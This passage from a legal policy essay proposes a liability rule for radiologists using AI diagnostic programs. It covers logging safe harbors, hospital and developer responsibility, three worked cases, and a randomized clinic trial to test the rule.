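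Hospitals might also falsify logs. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes capping a deployer's liability only for conduct that secure hardware can confirm. Such hardware can verify which model ran and how much computing power it used, but not whether the result harmed anyone. A similar system could prove that the radiologist saved her finding before the program's result appeared, as long as the hospital couldn't alter the record. Audits would still be necessary because the record couldn't prove that she had thought about the scan.

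### Errors no user can catch

Doctors can't catch some AI errors, even when they check. Bettelheim reports concerns that an AI might misjudge how urgent a case is without the attending doctor knowing. A radiologist also can't verify a cancer-risk score based on textures too faint for her to see. Making her record a first opinion in such cases would create evidence of a check that couldn't have caught the error. The safe harbor should protect her if she uses the tool for its approved purpose, and the hospital and developer should be responsible for its accuracy.

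Htin argues that having a person involved is not enough. In a 2016 experiment, people in a simulated fire all followed a robot toward a blocked exit, even though it had malfunctioned earlier and a safe route was clearly marked. Htin would require deployers to design the work so that people can catch errors, and to train them on how the AI fails. If an AI caused an injury that nobody could explain, Htin would have courts presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognized process for managing risk. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor the system and report failures.

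The duties on deployers are sensible, but Htin's defense for developers has the same weakness as other compliance safe harbors. A developer could complete every step of a risk framework and still sell a program that misses too many tumors. Courts should require evidence of how accurate the program is on patients like the hospital's own.

These duties could be too expensive for a small clinic. Mayrhofer explains that German law requires only precautions that are possible and reasonable, and argues that courts could expect more from wealthy market leaders than from small firms. Small clinics could share an auditing service. Training may also lead people to trust a reliable program too much, because it gives them more experience with it.

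### Who pays the patient

If the law protects the radiologist, an injured patient needs someone else to sue. Under the proposal by Chandra and colleagues, a deployer would set money aside before using an AI system and forfeit it to people the system harmed. If the fund held $2 million and five patients each suffered $1 million of harm, each would get $400,000. The plan also pays only people who had formally contributed money to oppose the system, which few patients would think to do. Chandra and colleagues consider it unsuitable where harm is delayed or disputed, as the harm from a missed tumor often is.

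A simpler option is to make hospitals pay for every injury involving an AI error, but this could discourage them from using good programs. Suppose a hospital without AI misses 10 tumors a year and has to pay for the four its staff missed through negligence. If a program reduces the misses to six but the hospital has to pay for all six, it pays more even though fewer patients are harmed.

A better solution is to protect the radiologist but not the hospital. The patient could bring an ordinary negligence claim against the hospital over the reading, and the hospital could not use the radiologist's presumption. Mayrhofer notes that an organization is usually easier to identify than the individual responsible, and better able to pay. This rule should apply to every hospital that uses such a program, because otherwise hospitals could avoid it by refusing to adopt the protocol.

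Hospitals would probably pay more for insurance, and radiologists might fear their employer instead of a jury. But the hospital could judge a radiologist on thousands of scans, while a jury sees only the one that went wrong. Patients injured without negligence would still usually get nothing. A public fund could compensate them, but taxpayers, hospitals or developers would have to finance it.

### A model rule for the radiologist

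A law for the radiologist in the opening case could read as follows.

1. A court will presume that a radiologist took due care if the log shows that she viewed the whole scan and saved her own finding before the AI program showed its result. If the two differed, she must also have written down which she followed and why.
2. If the approval states that radiologists cannot check a program's output for themselves, she only has to use it for its approved purpose.
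3. The patient may disprove the presumption. If he argues that she should have seen something on the scan, radiologists who do not know the outcome must first read it among other scans.
4. The presumption does not apply if she ignored a specific warning that she had before signing. The missed abnormality itself is not a warning.
5. Agreeing or disagreeing with the program does not by itself prove care or negligence. Skipping a required step may be evidence of negligence. Either side may tell the jury about the program's error rates.
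6. The hospital must give radiologists enough time, keep the logs, allow independent audits and act on the results.
7. The patient may sue the hospital over a negligent reading, and the hospital may not use the presumption. The developer must repay the hospital for losses that occurred because the program was less accurate than advertised. If no radiologist could have caught the error, the developer must compensate the patient unless it proves that the program was as accurate as advertised.
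8. Approval of the program and protocol lasts one year. It ends earlier if monitoring sets off an alarm or someone makes a change that the approval does not cover. The radiologist keeps her protection until the hospital tells her that approval has ended.

### Three cases under the rule

Suppose the radiologist carefully examines the whole scan, saves "no sign of cancer," and then sees that the program has marked nothing. Eight months later, another doctor finds the tumor. Five radiologists read the original scan without knowing about the later diagnosis, and only one sees the tumor. The presumption protects her. The patient can still sue the hospital, but he will probably lose because most careful readers would have missed the tumor too. If four of the five had found it, a jury could reasonably hold both the radiologist and the hospital liable.

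In the second case, she saves "normal" four seconds after opening the scan, then approves the program's result. The log shows that most of the images never appeared on her screen. She gets no presumption, and the patient can use the log against her and the hospital. But if she had scrolled through every image without paying attention, the log would support the presumption, and the patient would have to rely on the five independent readers. The rule can therefore protect a careless radiologist if the tumor was hard to see.

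In the third case, the program flags a spot that she has already recorded as a scar. She writes that it hasn't changed in three years and doesn't order a biopsy. The spot turns out to be cancer. The presumption protects her because her disagreement with the program doesn't count against her, and three of the five independent readers would also have left the spot alone. She would lose that protection if the earlier scan report had warned that the spot was growing.

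### Testing the rule before adopting it widely

A state could test this rule at 60 clinics. For the first year, the law would stay the same, and all the clinics would record what radiologists and AI programs did. This would provide a baseline, which federal investigators lacked when they tried to measure defensive medicine in Maine.

The state would then randomly assign 20 clinics to continue as before, 20 to use the checking steps without legal protection, and 20 to use them with protection. Comparing the last two groups would show the effect of the protection itself. The state would randomize whole clinics because colleagues share habits and software. The legislature would have to authorize the different rules, and the hospital should be liable in all three groups so that no patient loses compensation because of where he was treated.

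Phased adoption may be easier to pass into law. Every clinic would adopt the checking steps first and receive legal protection later, on a randomly chosen date. Researchers would compare protected clinics with those still waiting. But an AI update partway through could change the results, and clinics might change their behavior before their own protection began.

| Measure | How to collect it | How it could mislead |
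|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI advice caught | Test scans and independent audits | Radiologists may recognize the tests |
| Correct AI advice rejected | The same tests and audits | Clinics may have different mixes of easy and hard cases |
| Unnecessary tests | Expert review of a sample of follow-up scans and biopsies | A test that finds nothing may still have been reasonable |
| Patient harm | Late cancer diagnoses and complications from biopsies | Serious harm is rare and may take years to appear |
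| Compensation | How many injured patients receive payment, how much, how soon and from whom | Few claims could mean few injuries or discouraged patients |

The trial would need to be large. Suppose protection reduced the share of wrong AI advice that radiologists catch from 70% to 60%. Each group would need about 350 AI errors for an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual level of statistical significance. If the AI errs in 2% of scans, each group would need around 18,000 scans, and more in practice because readings at the same clinic tend to be similar. Test scans would reduce this number.

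Patient harm would be much harder to measure. If one scan in 2,000 led to serious harm, detecting a one-fifth reduction would take more than 700,000 scans per group. The state should therefore start with test scans and agree in advance to stop the trial if protected radiologists catch far fewer errors. Otherwise, the trial should continue for several years, because experienced radiologists may keep their old habits for a while. Researchers should also ask the radiologists each year whether they know about the protection and trust it.
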